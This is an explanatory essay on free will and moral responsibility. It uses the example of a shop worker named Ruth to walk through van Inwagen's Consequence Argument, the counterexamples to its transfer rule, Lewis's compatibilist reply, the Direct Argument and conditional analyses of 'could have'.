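# Free will, determinism and moral responsibility: why our intuitions conflict

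## The problem in five claims that cannot all be true

Free will is whatever control over one's actions moral responsibility requires. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether people have it. Most of the modern dispute concerns determinism, the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. If determinism is true, the past seems to have settled what each person will do before they were born. If it is false, some of what people do seems to happen by chance. Neither looks much like control, yet hardly anyone doubts that some people deserve blame for some of what they do.

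Suppose Ruth, who works in a shop, is alone with the till at closing time. She is a competent adult, nobody is threatening her, and she is not in desperate need. She thinks for a few minutes about what her employer would lose and how likely she is to get caught, and then she takes two hundred pounds. Most people would blame Ruth without first finding out whether the laws of physics are deterministic.

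### What the words mean

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* explains determinism with two propositions. Let P be a complete description of the universe 100 million years ago, and let L be all the laws of nature. Determinism is the thesis that P and L together entail a single future. If determinism is true, P and L entail that Ruth takes the money, even though P describes a time before humans existed. Whether determinism is true is an open question in physics, since quantum theory has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations.

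Determinism and predictability are different, though people often confuse them. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace encouraged the confusion by imagining an intelligence that knows every force and position in nature and calculates the whole future from them. But the laws could fix what Ruth will do without anyone being able to work it out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, later mathematics showed that no intelligence inside a world like ours could have enough computing power for this calculation. And a colleague who knows Ruth well might predict the theft quite reliably even if the laws left some things to chance.

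Determinism also differs from fatalism, the thesis that certain things will happen whatever anyone does. If Ruth were fated to end up with the money, she would get it even if she decided to lock the till and go home. Determinism does not imply this. Her deliberation is among the causes of the theft, and if she had decided against it, the money would, other things being equal, have stayed where it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) reports that incompatibilists, who hold that nobody could be free and responsible if determinism were true, mostly agree with their opponents about this. They worry that, under determinism, Ruth's decision itself had sufficient causes long before she existed.

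There is also a purely logical argument for fatalism. If it was already true last week that Ruth would steal today, the reasoning goes, then she had to steal. Nearly all philosophers reject this inference, because a statement about what Ruth will do can be true even if she is able to do something else.

The definition of free will given above is deliberately thin, and it has critics. Peter van Inwagen, whose 1983 book shaped much of the current debate, prefers to start from abilities. In *Metaphysics* (2009), he compares a person making a decision to a traveller at a fork in the road, and says she has free will if she is at least sometimes able to take more than one fork. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2025), he recommends dropping the phrase "free will" altogether, arguing that philosophers no longer mean one thing by it. He has a point, but the thin definition has the advantage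 of leaving open whether responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, which is one of the things in dispute.

"Responsible" also has two senses. Ruth was responsible for the till in the sense that looking after it was her job, and she is responsible for the missing money in the sense that its absence is her fault. Only the second sense matters here. To be morally responsible for something is to be a proper target of praise or blame for it. Causing it is not enough, since a falling branch can break a windscreen and nobody blames the branch.

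Even then, there are different reasons for blaming someone. Ruth's employer might blame her to stop her doing it again, or to deter other staff. Or he might think she deserves it simply because she knew what she was doing. This last reason appeals to basic desert, which means deserving praise, blame or punishment just because of what one knowingly did, whether or not the response does any good. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats basic desert as the centre of the philosophical debate, and adds that the justification of imprisonment rests largely on it. The dispute would be much less heated without it, because nobody thinks that determinism would make deterrence pointless.

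### The five claims

Van Inwagen gave the problem its general shape in an essay of 2008, which Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) quotes at length. There are seemingly unanswerable arguments, he wrote, that free will is incompatible with determinism, that it is incompatible with indeterminism, and that moral responsibility requires it. Yet moral responsibility evidently exists. So at least one of the arguments contains a mistake, and the problem of free will is to find it. Separating out the premises gives five claims:

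1. People sometimes deserve blame for what they do.
2. A person deserves blame for an act only if the act was up to that person.
3. If something follows from facts that are not up to a person, it is not up to that person either.
4. If determinism is true, every act follows from the remote past and the laws of nature, which are up to nobody.
5. If an act is not determined, whether it happens is a matter of chance, and chance is up to nobody.

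Ruth's case supports the first claim. The second explains why certain excuses work. If someone had forced her hand into the till, or held a knife to her child, people would withdraw most or all of the blame, and the natural explanation is that what happened was no longer up to her.

The third claim, a transfer principle, is that if a person has no choice about certain facts, she has no choice about what follows from them either. Suppose the power fails in the shop overnight and the ice cream melts. Ruth had no choice about the power failing, or about the fact that ice cream melts in a freezer without power. It would be odd to insist that she had a choice about the melting. Van Inwagen built a formal proof on a principle of this kind, and critics have examined the proof line by line.

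Claim 4 combines the definition of determinism with the observation that nobody controls the laws of nature or what the universe was like 100 million years ago.

For claim 5, suppose that Ruth's decision depended on an event in her brain that could have gone either way, even with everything before it the same. According to lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, van Inwagen thinks this would not help, because if Ruth could make the event go one way rather than the other, it would no longer be undetermined. If she could not, it is hard to see how its outcome was up to her.

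The contradiction now follows in a few steps. Call an act "determined" if the remote past and the laws together entail that it happens.

1. Suppose that Ruth deserves blame for taking the money.
2. Then taking the money was up to Ruth (claim 2).
3. The act was either determined or not determined (a truism).
4. Suppose it was determined. Then it followed from the remote past and the laws, and neither of those was up to Ruth (claim 4).
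5. So the act was not up to Ruth (claim 3).
6. Suppose instead that it was not determined. Then whether it happened was chance, and so again the act was not up to Ruth (claim 5).
7. Either way, the act was not up to Ruth. This contradicts line 2, so Ruth does not deserve blame.
8. The argument used no fact about Ruth that is not true of everyone else. So nobody ever deserves blame for anything, which contradicts claim 1.

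The argument covers both the case where determinism is true and the case where it is false, so readers don't need to know which holds. It also applies to each act separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal determinism describes an imaginary world in which a particle appears without cause once every thousand years, while the laws fix everything in between. Determinism is strictly false in that world, but a theft committed between two of these events could still follow from facts that obtained well before the thief's birth. Lines 4 and 5 would then apply to the theft with only a slight change to what counts as "the remote past".

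Smaller groups of the claims also have surprising consequences. Claims 1 to 4 together entail that determinism is false, so anyone who accepts them has drawn a conclusion about the physical world from the conviction that people like Ruth deserve blame, which is a strange basis for it. Just as strangely, claims 1, 2 and 5 entail that every blameworthy act is determined.

### Which claim to give up

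Compatibilists hold that people could be free and responsible even if determinism were true. They have to dispute the determined half of the argument, and their oldest objection concerns the meaning of "up to". The Stoics believed that causes determine all human choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), the Stoic Chrysippus answered that an action is up to you when it comes about through you, meaning that it is determined by your own choice, grounded in how you see your options, and not by an outside force. David Hume gave a similar account in the eighteenth century. He defined liberty as the power to act or not act as one's will determines, and thought that everyone has it except prisoners in chains.

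If "up to Ruth" means "came about through Ruth's own choice", claim 2 is still plausible but claim 3 is false. Neither the state of the universe 100 million years ago nor the laws came about through Ruth's choice, but the theft did, even if it followed from them.

Other compatibilists keep a more demanding reading, on which an act is up to Ruth only if she was able to do something else. Some of them deny claim 3 and others deny claim 4. The American philosopher David Lewis denied claim 4, in a way. He argued that a person in a deterministic world may be able to act differently, although the laws would have been slightly different if she had. A third group, following Harry Frankfurt's work of 1969, accept that Ruth may have been unable to do otherwise but argue that blame doesn't require that ability. On the demanding reading, they reject claim 2. They could equally say that "up to" should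 never have meant an ability to do otherwise.

This can make the dispute look verbal. What a person "can" do depends on which facts one holds fixed. An Estonian can speak Finnish in the sense that she would learn it quickly, but not in the sense that she could work as an interpreter tomorrow. Likewise, Ruth could have closed the till given her hands, her wits and the opportunity, but not given the entire past and the laws of nature. Perhaps compatibilists assert the first claim, incompatibilists assert the second, and both are right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on arguments for incompatibilism, van Inwagen rejects this suggestion. He holds that both sides mean what ordinary speakers mean when they weigh up their options, and that either he or Lewis is wrong. Even if both sides were right, someone would still have to say which sense matters for blaming Ruth.

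Libertarians are incompatibilists who believe that people have free will, and therefore that some choices are not determined. (The name is unrelated to the political movement.) They give up claim 5, in which the word "chance" is ambiguous. If "chance" means "not fixed in advance", then an undetermined act is a matter of chance by definition, but it is no longer obvious that such an act is up to nobody. If "chance" means "outside anyone's control", then a chance act is obviously up to nobody, but it takes an argument to show that an undetermined act is a matter of chance. An undetermined act can have causes, since a cause may make its effect likely without guaranteeing it. Some libertarians think that Ruth's reasons cause her choice in this way, some think that Ruth herself causes it, and a few think that nothing does.

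Immanuel Kant belongs roughly in the middle group. Bonicalzi and De Caro (2025), in *The History and Philosophy of Free Will*, summarise a reading on which Kant combined agents' free choice with strict determinism throughout nature. On this reading, he held that no evidence could establish this freedom, but that morality gives people practical grounds to believe in it. Removing an ambiguity does not show what Ruth's control over an undetermined choice would consist in. *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* raises this difficulty in what it calls the Assimilation Argument, according to which libertarians have no plausible way to distinguish the undetermined acts they count as free from openly randomised outcomes that nobody would count as free.

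Responsibility sceptics accept the argument and give up claim 1. They agree that Ruth took the money knowingly and for her own reasons, and that her employer may have good grounds to take back her keys, but they deny that she deserves to suffer for it. Hard determinists, an older group, reach this verdict because they think determinism is true, so a discovery in physics might change their minds. It wouldn't matter to sceptics such as Galen Strawson, who hold that the required kind of freedom is impossible for creatures like us.

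### How philosophers divide

In 2020, 1,758 professional philosophers responded to the PhilPapers survey question *Free will*, which listed compatibilism, libertarianism and no free will as options. Of these, 59.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8 per cent libertarianism and 11.2 per cent no free will. Another 4.6 per cent were undecided, and 2.5 per cent found the question too unclear to answer. Opinion had changed little since the 2009 survey. Among comparable departments, compatibilism rose from 59.1 to 62.8 per cent, while libertarianism fell from 13.8 to 12.8 per cent and no free will from 12.2 to 10.0 per cent.

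The 59 per cent figure does not show a majority against any one of the five claims, because compatibilists disagree about which claim is false. The question was also about free will, not desert, so a respondent could believe in free will and still doubt that anyone deserves to suffer. Many philosophers now use "compatibilism" for the view that responsibility is compatible with determinism, and some of them concede that in a deterministic world nobody could ever do otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on arguments for incompatibilism describes a growing consensus on that point in the specialist literature. So the majority probably includes people who think that if determinism is true, Ruth could not have left the money alone, but who would still blame her.

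## The argument that a fixed past and fixed laws leave no choice

Claims 3 and 4 together imply that nobody would have any choice in a deterministic world. Incompatibilists have tried to prove this with the Consequence Argument, named for the idea that under determinism everything people do is a consequence of the past and the laws. Carl Ginet defended an argument of this kind in 1966, and van Inwagen argued in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975) that determinism conflicts with the ability to act otherwise. His 1983 book contains three formal versions. Most later discussion concerns the third, because one of its rules turned out to be invalid.

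### The proof

"Np" abbreviates "p is true, and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p". "□p" means that p is necessarily true, so that it would hold even if the past and the laws of nature were different. "p → q" is the logician's "if p, then q", which is false only when p is true and q is false. Van Inwagen then proposed two rules:

- **Alpha:** from □p, infer Np.
- **Beta:** from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

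Alpha is hard to doubt, because nobody has a choice about whether two and two make four. Beta is a formal version of claim 3, the transfer principle that the melting ice cream illustrated.

Let P₀ describe the complete state of the world at some time before there were people, let L be all the laws of nature, and let R be the truth that Ruth takes the money. If determinism is true, the proof runs as follows:

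1. □((P₀ & L) → R). This follows from determinism. There is no possible situation with that past and those laws in which Ruth leaves the money alone.
2. □(P₀ → (L → R)). This is line 1 rearranged. "If both P₀ and L, then R" is equivalent to "if P₀, then if L, then R".
3. N(P₀ → (L → R)). Line 2 states a necessary truth, so by alpha nobody has a choice about it.
4. NP₀. This is a premise: nobody has, or ever had, a choice about what the world was like before there were people.
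5. N(L → R). This follows from lines 3 and 4 by beta. Nobody has a choice about whether Ruth takes the money if those are the laws.
6. NL. This is the other premise: nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. NR. This follows from lines 5 and 6 by beta. Ruth takes the money, and nobody, including Ruth, ever had a choice about it.

Any other truth could replace R, so the conclusion is that determinism leaves nobody a choice about anything.

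The proof resembles the logical argument for fatalism, which moves invalidly from "necessarily, if p then q" and the truth of p to "necessarily q". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, beta is different because both of its premises contain the operator N. But N means "nobody has a choice about", not "necessarily", so beta needs its own support. Van Inwagen relied mainly on examples. For example, if nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes in a certain year, and nobody has a choice about whether life on earth ends if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether life on earth ends. He admitted in 1983 that he knew of no accepted rule from which he could derive beta.

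Some early critics rejected beta by analysing ability in terms of what a person would do if she tried. Incompatibilists replied that beta was more plausible than any such analysis, and for about a decade many of them thought this reply was enough.

### The coin that nobody tosses

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that alpha and beta together imply a principle called agglomeration: if nobody has a choice about p and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about whether both are true. Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, sets out the derivation:

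1. □(p → (q → (p & q))), a truth of logic.
2. Np, an assumption.
3. Nq, another assumption.
4. N(p → (q → (p & q))), from line 1 by alpha.
5. N(q → (p & q)), from lines 2 and 4 by beta.
6. N(p & q), from lines 3 and 5 by beta.

Now suppose that Ruth has a fair coin in her pocket, which she could toss but doesn't. Let p be "the coin does not land heads" and q be "the coin does not land tails". Both are true, because the coin never lands. Ruth has no choice about p, since she cannot make a fair coin land heads, and likewise she has no choice about q. But she does have a choice about whether both are true, because if she tossed the coin, it would land heads or tails, and either p or q would be false. So agglomeration fails. Agglomeration follows from alpha and beta, and alpha looks safe, so beta must be invalid.

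*A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* (Gustafsson 2017) quotes Erik Carlson's direct counterexample to beta, which uses the same coin. As before, p is "the coin does not land heads", and r is now "nobody tosses the coin". The conditional p → r would be false only if someone tossed the coin and it landed tails. Ruth cannot ensure that, so she has no choice about the conditional. She also has no choice about p, yet she obviously has a choice about r.

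In both cases, having a choice about something means being able to ensure that it is false. Turner (2009), in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Naturalism*, takes this natural reading from Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield. Van Inwagen conceded in 2000 that his original rule was invalid.

Thomas Crisp and Warfield defended beta against the coin example by asking whether the coin is in a deterministic world. If it isn't, incompatibilists can restrict beta to deterministic worlds, the only ones they need it for. If it is, anyone who says that Ruth could have tossed the coin has assumed compatibilism. Bajić, in *The Consequence Argument*, defends Carlson's reply that the story can leave open what kind of world it is set in. Carlson also pointed out that beta holds trivially if one assumes both determinism and incompatibilism, because nobody then has a choice about anything. This seems right,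 because if the only admissible tests of beta assume incompatibilism, beta can't be a reason to believe incompatibilism.

Timothy O'Connor suggested a different restriction: beta applies only when p becomes true before q does. Carlson offered a counterexample. A machine will toss a coin once, or twice if Ruth presses a button. She presses it, and the coin lands heads both times. She had no choice about the first toss landing heads. She also couldn't have ensured that the first toss landed heads and the second didn't, because if she had not pressed the button, the first toss might have landed tails. So she had no choice about the conditional "if the first toss lands heads, a second toss lands heads". But she did have a choice about the second toss landing heads, because she could have prevented that toss by not pressing the button.

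A more technical defence relies on the logic of counterfactuals, or conditionals about what would have happened. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, either the coin would have landed heads if Ruth had tossed it, or it would not have, even if no one could find out which. Either way, she was able to do something that would have made one of the two original statements false, so one of the counterexample's premises is false. Merlussi (2022), in *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)*, shows that the original beta is valid on this theory. Many philosophers reject the theory, though, because they think there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed.

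### Repairing the rule

David Widerker had already suggested in 1987 that beta should require p to necessarily imply q: from Np and □(p → q), infer Nq. This rule avoids the coin cases, because a coin that doesn't land heads doesn't necessarily stay in someone's pocket. It also shortens the proof. Nobody has a choice about whether P₀ and L are both true. Necessarily, if they are, Ruth takes the money. So nobody has a choice about whether she takes it.

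However, the premise now concerns the past and the laws together. Without agglomeration, it does not follow from the separate claims that nobody has a choice about the past and that nobody has a choice about the laws. Finch and Warfield replied that tossing the coin might falsify "it does not land heads" and might falsify "it does not land tails". But nothing anyone can do even might falsify a truth about the remote past or the laws, so they argued that the coin case gives no reason to doubt the combined premise.

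Van Inwagen put this "might" into the definition. He now calls a truth untouchable if no human being has ever been able to act in such a way that, if they did, it might be false. "The coin does not land heads" is not untouchable, because Ruth could toss the coin and it might land heads. The coin case therefore no longer has true premises and is no longer a counterexample. Michael Huemer had proposed a definition that uses "would" instead, on which p is true and would still be true if anyone did anything they are able to do. On the standard logic of counterfactuals, the two definitions are equivalent.

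These definitions let philosophers prove the transfer rules instead of collecting examples. In *Incompatibilism proved*, Pruss (2013) derives Widerker's rule from a principle called weakening: if q would be true if someone did A, and q cannot be true without r, then r would also be true if they did A. Suppose P₀ and L would both have been true whatever anyone did. Since they cannot both be true unless Ruth takes the money, she would have taken it whatever anyone did. Pruss concludes that the debate should be about whether the past and the laws are up to us, not about transfer rules.

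Hausmann thinks that "one axiom" understates what the derivation requires, since it also needs rules for reasoning about all agents and all acts. He supplies those rules and proves van Inwagen's own rule, which has two separate premises. Suppose that p and p → q are both untouchable. If a person did any of the things she is able to do, both would still be true. Whatever follows logically from things that would be true would also be true, so q would be true. This holds for every person and every act she is able to do, and q is in fact true because p and p → q are, so q is untouchable. Agglomeration is also valid on this reading, which removes the worry about Widerker's combined premise.

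Some logicians deny that if a claim would be true under an impossible condition, everything that follows from it would be true too. Hausmann's proof doesn't depend on impossible conditions, because whatever someone is able to do is possible for them. In *Counterfactuals, Counteractuals, and Free Choice*, Lampert and Merlussi (2020) still find counterexamples to Widerker's rule when its premises contain a technical operator for "actually", and they propose a replacement.

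In *A Problem for Counterfactual Sufficiency*, Waldrop (2022) objects to an older reading, on which Ruth can falsify p if she can do something such that, if she did it, p *would* be false. Suppose she had tossed the coin and it had landed heads. By a widely accepted rule about counterfactuals, if two things both happen, then the second would happen if the first did. So Ruth would count as having been able to falsify "the coin does not land heads", even though tossing a coin gives nobody control over how it lands. Anyone who wants to keep the older reading has to give up that rule, whereas the "might" reading avoids the problem.

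The term "untouchable" has oddities of its own. Hausmann describes a barber, Bart, who is able to shave himself and does so. Under the accompanying definition of falsifying, Bart is able to falsify every falsehood, including "2 + 2 = 5", because he is able to do something and the falsehood is false when he does it. This doesn't affect the proof, because P₀ and L are truths, but it shows that "untouchable" is a technical term. The original premises were persuasive partly because everyone understands what it means to have no choice about something, and that understanding doesn't automatically carry over to a technical substitute.

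### What the premises have to say

Hausmann leaves the premises open, so a compatibilist can accept his whole proof and deny that P₀ or L is untouchable. The "might" definition even gives compatibilists more room, because it is harder for a truth to be untouchable than to be something nobody can ensure is false. Gustafsson shows that incompatibilists need the stronger reading for only one premise. They can say that nobody is able to act so that the past *might* have been different, and that nobody is able to act so that the laws *would* have been different. In a later paper, Gustafsson (2020), in *Dennett and Taylor's Alleged Refutation of the Consequence Argument*, restates this version as a proof by contradiction, which for Ruth comes to this:

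1. Suppose determinism is true, and Ruth was able to leave the money alone.
2. If she had left it, then either the past or the laws would have been different, because the actual past and laws entail that she takes it.
3. Nothing she was able to do is such that the past might have been different if she had done it.
4. So if she had left the money, the laws would have been different.
5. But nobody is able to act so that the laws would have been different.
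6. So Ruth was not able to leave the money alone.

The paper answers Daniel Dennett and Christopher Taylor, who had accused incompatibilists of an elementary logical mistake: relying on the rule that if someone has the power to cause one thing, and that thing entails another, then she has the power to cause the other. This rule is invalid on a plausible account of causal power, but the proof above does not use it. Steps 1 to 4 do not give Ruth a power to cause a change in the laws. They only describe what would have been true if she had used the ability that compatibilists say she has.

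The original proof is also limited in scope. Incompatibilism concerns every possible deterministic world, but the proof relies on a time before people existed, and Joseph Campbell objected that there need not have been one. His objection doesn't affect the argument about the actual world, which did have such a time. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Ginet's Principle*, avoids the objection with a different formulation. He considers all the possible worlds that might have been actual if someone had done something they were able to do. His two premises are that all these worlds have the actual laws and that each shares at least one momentary state with the actual world. In a deterministic world, the laws and one momentary state settle everything else. So only the actual world is left, and nobody is able to do anything except what they do. Van Inwagen thinks each premise is necessary if it is true at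 all.

### Lewis on breaking the laws

In 1981 David Lewis published an answer that most compatibilists still start from. He accepted that if determinism is true and Ruth was able to leave the money, then she was able to do something that would have happened only if a law had been broken. But he denied that she was therefore able to break a law. To break a law, in his sense, she would have to do something that itself violated the law or caused a violation, and nobody can do that.

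On Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, the difference is one of timing. If Ruth had left the money, the past would have been the same until shortly before her decision. Then a small event that the actual laws rule out would have occurred. Perhaps a few neurons would have fired, and she would have had second thoughts and closed the till. Lewis called such an event a miracle only in relation to the actual laws, because a law with an exception would not have been a law, at least not without some qualification. The violation would have been over before Ruth touched the till, so closing it would neither have been the violation nor have caused it.

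Other compatibilists think that when we ask what would have happened, we should keep the laws exactly as they are. On their view, if Ruth had closed the till, the past would have been different all the way back to the Big Bang. They can draw the same distinction by saying that she was able to do something that required a different past, but not anything that would have caused one.

Pruss (2010), in *Lewis on what we can do*, identifies the principle that Lewis has to reject: if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did, then I can make B happen. The principle is false as stated. Ruth can scratch her nose, and if she did, the earth would still go round the sun, but she can't make the earth go round the sun. An incompatibilist could exclude this counterexample by limiting the principle to cases where B would not have happened otherwise. Lewis can reply that the tiny miracle is a counterexample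 even to the limited principle, because the miracle comes before the act and helps to cause it.

So he avoids giving Ruth an incredible power, but he still has to deny step 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that incompatibilists have a point here. Many people find it hard to believe that anyone has even the weaker ability. We can understand the limits on human power to mean that nothing we do can affect the past or the laws, or that we can do only what is consistent with both. Compatibilists need a reason to prefer the first interpretation.

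Van Inwagen tries to show how strange the weaker ability is. At five o'clock, the past and the laws already settle that Tim will drink a third martini at 7.07. A compatibilist may say that Tim is able to stop at two, but he will not do so unless something causally impossible happens first. Suppose you are convinced that the past and the laws settle that you will answer "yes" to a question next week, and a friend whose life depends on it begs you to promise to say "no". You would probably refuse, saying that you couldn't keep the promise. Your friend can reply that if you are a compatibilist, you have no right to say that you couldn't. Van Inwagen is not sure what the compatibilist should answer. A compatibilist could say that nobody should promise what they are certain they won't do, even if they are able to do it, which would explain the refusal without settling whether the ability exists.

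Van Inwagen advises compatibilists to accept the odd consequence and argue that it is harmless. Nobody would ever see such a miracle, because it is determined that Tim will not use his ability to stop. Similarly, suppose a pane of glass is determined never to break. If someone threw a brick at it, it would break, and then it would not have been determined never to break. Nobody finds that mysterious. Van Inwagen doesn't think either side can refute the other here, and describes what he is doing as counting drawbacks.

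A sharper reply targets the timing of Lewis's miracle. He treated only the remote past as fixed, which left room for a miracle just before the decision. Ginet and Huemer argue that the remote past seems fixed because it is past, not because it is remote. If so, everything up to the moment of Ruth's act is fixed too, and the miracle could only occur in the act itself. Lewis would then have to say she has the power he said nobody has. The objection is serious, but its premise is less obvious than the premise that nobody can do anything about the dinosaurs. People sometimes say that if Ruth had closed the till, she would have had second thoughts a moment earlier, and they don't seem to mean that she had power over the past.

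### Laws as summaries

Some compatibilists question whether laws constrain anybody. According to a view named after Hume, laws of nature are general statements that summarise what happens over the whole history of the universe, including what people do, and they do not make it happen. Ruth's theft is then one of the facts the laws summarise. Helen Beebee and Alfred Mele have examined a form of compatibilism built on this view.

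If the laws depend on all of history, it is easy to deny that they are untouchable. Gustafsson argues that, in that case, what the laws will turn out to be is still open just after Ruth takes the money. She was able to do what she did, so she was able to do something such that L might have been false. The stronger, "might" version of the premise about laws therefore fails almost trivially on this view. If laws instead necessitate what happens, both versions of the premise look plausible, so the strength of the Consequence Argument depends partly on what laws are.

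The weaker premise, that nobody is able to act so that the laws *would* be false, is harder to reject. Suppose that the first time anybody was able to do otherwise was when Ruth acted, and that the past is fixed right up to her act. Gustafsson sees two difficulties for the claim that she was able to act so that the laws would be false. One is that she would need the power to break the actual laws, since there was no room for an earlier miracle. The other is that even if the laws could have been different, as the summary view allows, it doesn't follow that they are up to her.

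The other difficulty is luck. If Ruth had left the money instead of taking it, everything about her just beforehand would still have been the same, including her character and her thoughts about getting caught. So nothing about her could explain the different choice, and neither could the laws, because on this view they depend on what she does. Her leaving the money would then seem to be a matter of chance. Libertarians face the same problem under claim 5, and avoiding it was supposed to be one attraction of compatibilism. A compatibilist could still return to Lewis's view and deny that the immediate past is fixed, which would allow Ruth's thoughts to differ before she acted.

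Relying on transfer rules creates a problem for libertarians too. Many of them hope that free choices need nothing beyond ordinary, indeterministic physics. Turner replies that, if so, what people do would follow from the remote past, the laws and the outcomes of undetermined events among particles. If none of these is up to anyone, a similar argument shows that no act is up to anyone. Turner concludes that libertarians who accept the Consequence Argument must give up the view that everything people do depends on fundamental physics.

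### The Direct Argument

Even if the Consequence Argument is sound, it shows only that Ruth had no choice. To conclude that she doesn't deserve blame, one also needs claim 2, and Frankfurt's cases challenge the idea that blame requires an ability to do otherwise. In 1980 van Inwagen published an argument that avoids this problem. Philosophers call it the Direct Argument because it transfers lack of responsibility without mentioning choice or ability.

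Let "NRp" mean that p is true and nobody is, or ever has been, even partly responsible for the fact that p. We may infer NRp from □p (Rule A), and NRq from NRp and NR(p → q) (Rule B). The seven-line proof then works as before, with NR in place of N. Nobody is even partly responsible for the state of the world before there were people, or for the laws. So if determinism is true, nobody is even partly responsible for anything, including Ruth's theft.

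Compatibilists will find it much harder to question these premises. Lewis can say that Ruth was able to do something such that, if she had done it, the laws would have been different, but he would hardly want to say that she is responsible for the laws. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends almost entirely on rule B.

Mark Ravizza's 1994 counterexample to rule B involves an avalanche. In a later version, Betty plants and detonates explosives in a glacier, causing an avalanche that destroys an enemy camp. Nobody knows that the glacier is already eroding. If Betty had done nothing, ice and rock would have broken loose a little later and destroyed the camp at the same time. Nobody is responsible for the erosion, or for the fact that if the glacier is eroding, the camp is destroyed. By rule B, nobody is even partly responsible for the destruction of the camp. But Betty blew up the glacier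 on purpose, and her avalanche destroyed the camp.

One response is that Betty is responsible for destroying the camp in that particular way, but not for the fact that it was destroyed, since it would have been destroyed whatever she did. This fits van Inwagen's own views about responsibility for facts. The weakness of this response is that it has to say Betty is not even partly responsible for that fact. If two people each set off an avalanche big enough to bury the camp, it would be odd to say that neither is even partly responsible for the fact that it was buried.

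Warfield strengthened the rule by requiring p to entail q, much as Widerker had strengthened beta. A glacier can erode without destroying a camp, so Ravizza's original case no longer applies. Eleonore Stump and John Martin Fischer replied by expanding p to include the state of the glacier and its surroundings and the relevant laws, in enough detail to entail that the camp is destroyed. Nobody is responsible for those facts, yet Betty still seems responsible for the destruction.

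Michael McKenna pointed out that the story has two routes to the destruction of the camp, one through Betty's explosives and one through the erosion, and that only the erosion is beyond anyone's responsibility. In a deterministic world, only one route leads from the remote past to Ruth's theft, and it goes through her deliberation. So incompatibilists can limit rule B to cases with a single route, and the avalanche story does not refute the limited rule.

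Limiting the rule in this way leaves it with little support. The clear single-route examples in its favour are like the melting ice cream, where no competent adult thinks about what to do and then does it. When the single route includes someone's deliberation, compatibilists deny that lack of responsibility transfers, and incompatibilists can't use the rule to show that it does without assuming their conclusion. McKenna himself later raised this objection to the Direct Argument.

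## Whether responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise

The Consequence Argument concludes that Ruth had no choice about taking the money. That conclusion excuses her only if two assumptions are true. The first is that "Ruth could have left the money" means something that determinism rules out. The second is that she deserves blame only if that sentence is true. Until the 1960s compatibilists mostly attacked the first assumption. Since then many have attacked the second.

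### What "could have" means

Hume, in *Of Liberty and Necessity*, called the freedom he had defined a "hypothetical liberty", because it consists in what we would do if we chose. Twentieth-century philosophers developed this idea into the conditional analysis, on which "Ruth could have left the money" means "if Ruth had chosen to leave the money, she would have left it". The second sentence can be true in a deterministic world, since it concerns only what would have followed from a different choice, not whether the past allowed that choice.

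In 1912 the English philosopher G. E. Moore supported the analysis with ordinary examples. He could have walked a mile in twenty minutes one morning, but he could not have run two miles in five. He did neither, so "could" must mark some other difference between them. The obvious one is that he would have walked the mile if he had chosen to. Moore thought this also justifies treating a criminal differently from someone who catches a disease, because the crime depended on the criminal's will, and blame can influence the will. That is a reason to blame people to influence what they do later, but it leaves open whether anyone deserves blame.

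In *Freedom and Necessity* (1954), A. J. Ayer added two conditions. On his account, Ruth could have acted otherwise if she would have done so had she chosen to, if her act was also voluntary in a way that a kleptomaniac's thefts are not, and if nobody compelled her to choose as she did. A kleptomaniac may deliberate, but he will steal even if he resolves not to. Ruth would have closed the till if she had resolved to, and Ayer concluded that such a person acts freely even if her choice had causes.

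Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, answered this line of thought with a murderer who fires a shot, and with three statements:

- (a) He could have done otherwise.
- (b) If he had chosen to do otherwise, he would have done otherwise.
- (c) He could have chosen to do otherwise.

Compatibilists argued that "he could have done otherwise" means the same as "if he had chosen to do otherwise, he would have done otherwise." They held that the second statement is consistent with determinism and concluded that the first is too. Chisholm agreed that the second statement is consistent with determinism but denied that the two mean the same. Suppose a murderer could not have chosen to hold his fire. It may still be true that he would have held it if he had chosen to, yet he could not have done otherwise, because he could not have made that choice. To conclude that he could have done otherwise,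 we also need to know that he could have chosen to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) describes Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who doesn't know this, offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, yet she was not able to. Keith Lehrer had made the same point in 1968 with a person who cannot bring himself to choose a red sweet because it reminds him of blood. Ayer's extra conditions do not seem to help, because Danielle's decisions control what she does, unlike the kleptomaniac's, and nobody is compelling her.

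A compatibilist might apply the analysis again and say that Danielle could have chosen the blond puppy if she would have done so had she chosen to choose it. But then one can ask whether she could have chosen to choose it, and so on without end. Moore had seen the difficulty half a century before Chisholm. He pointed out that people can sometimes make themselves choose something by an effort, and that we rarely know for certain beforehand what someone will choose, so that in one sense several choices are "possible". He ended his chapter unsure whether these facts were enough for free will.

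The counterexamples refute the analysis but not compatibilism. Danielle can't pick up the blond puppy because of a phobia particular to her, and she would be just as unable to do so if the laws of nature were indeterministic. Ruth has no phobia that stops her from closing the till. Chisholm believed that if Ruth's beliefs and desires caused the theft, she was as helpless as a weak dam in a flood, but compatibilists don't have to agree. They did, however, lose their explanation of why Ruth could have chosen differently and Danielle could not.

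### Abilities as dispositions

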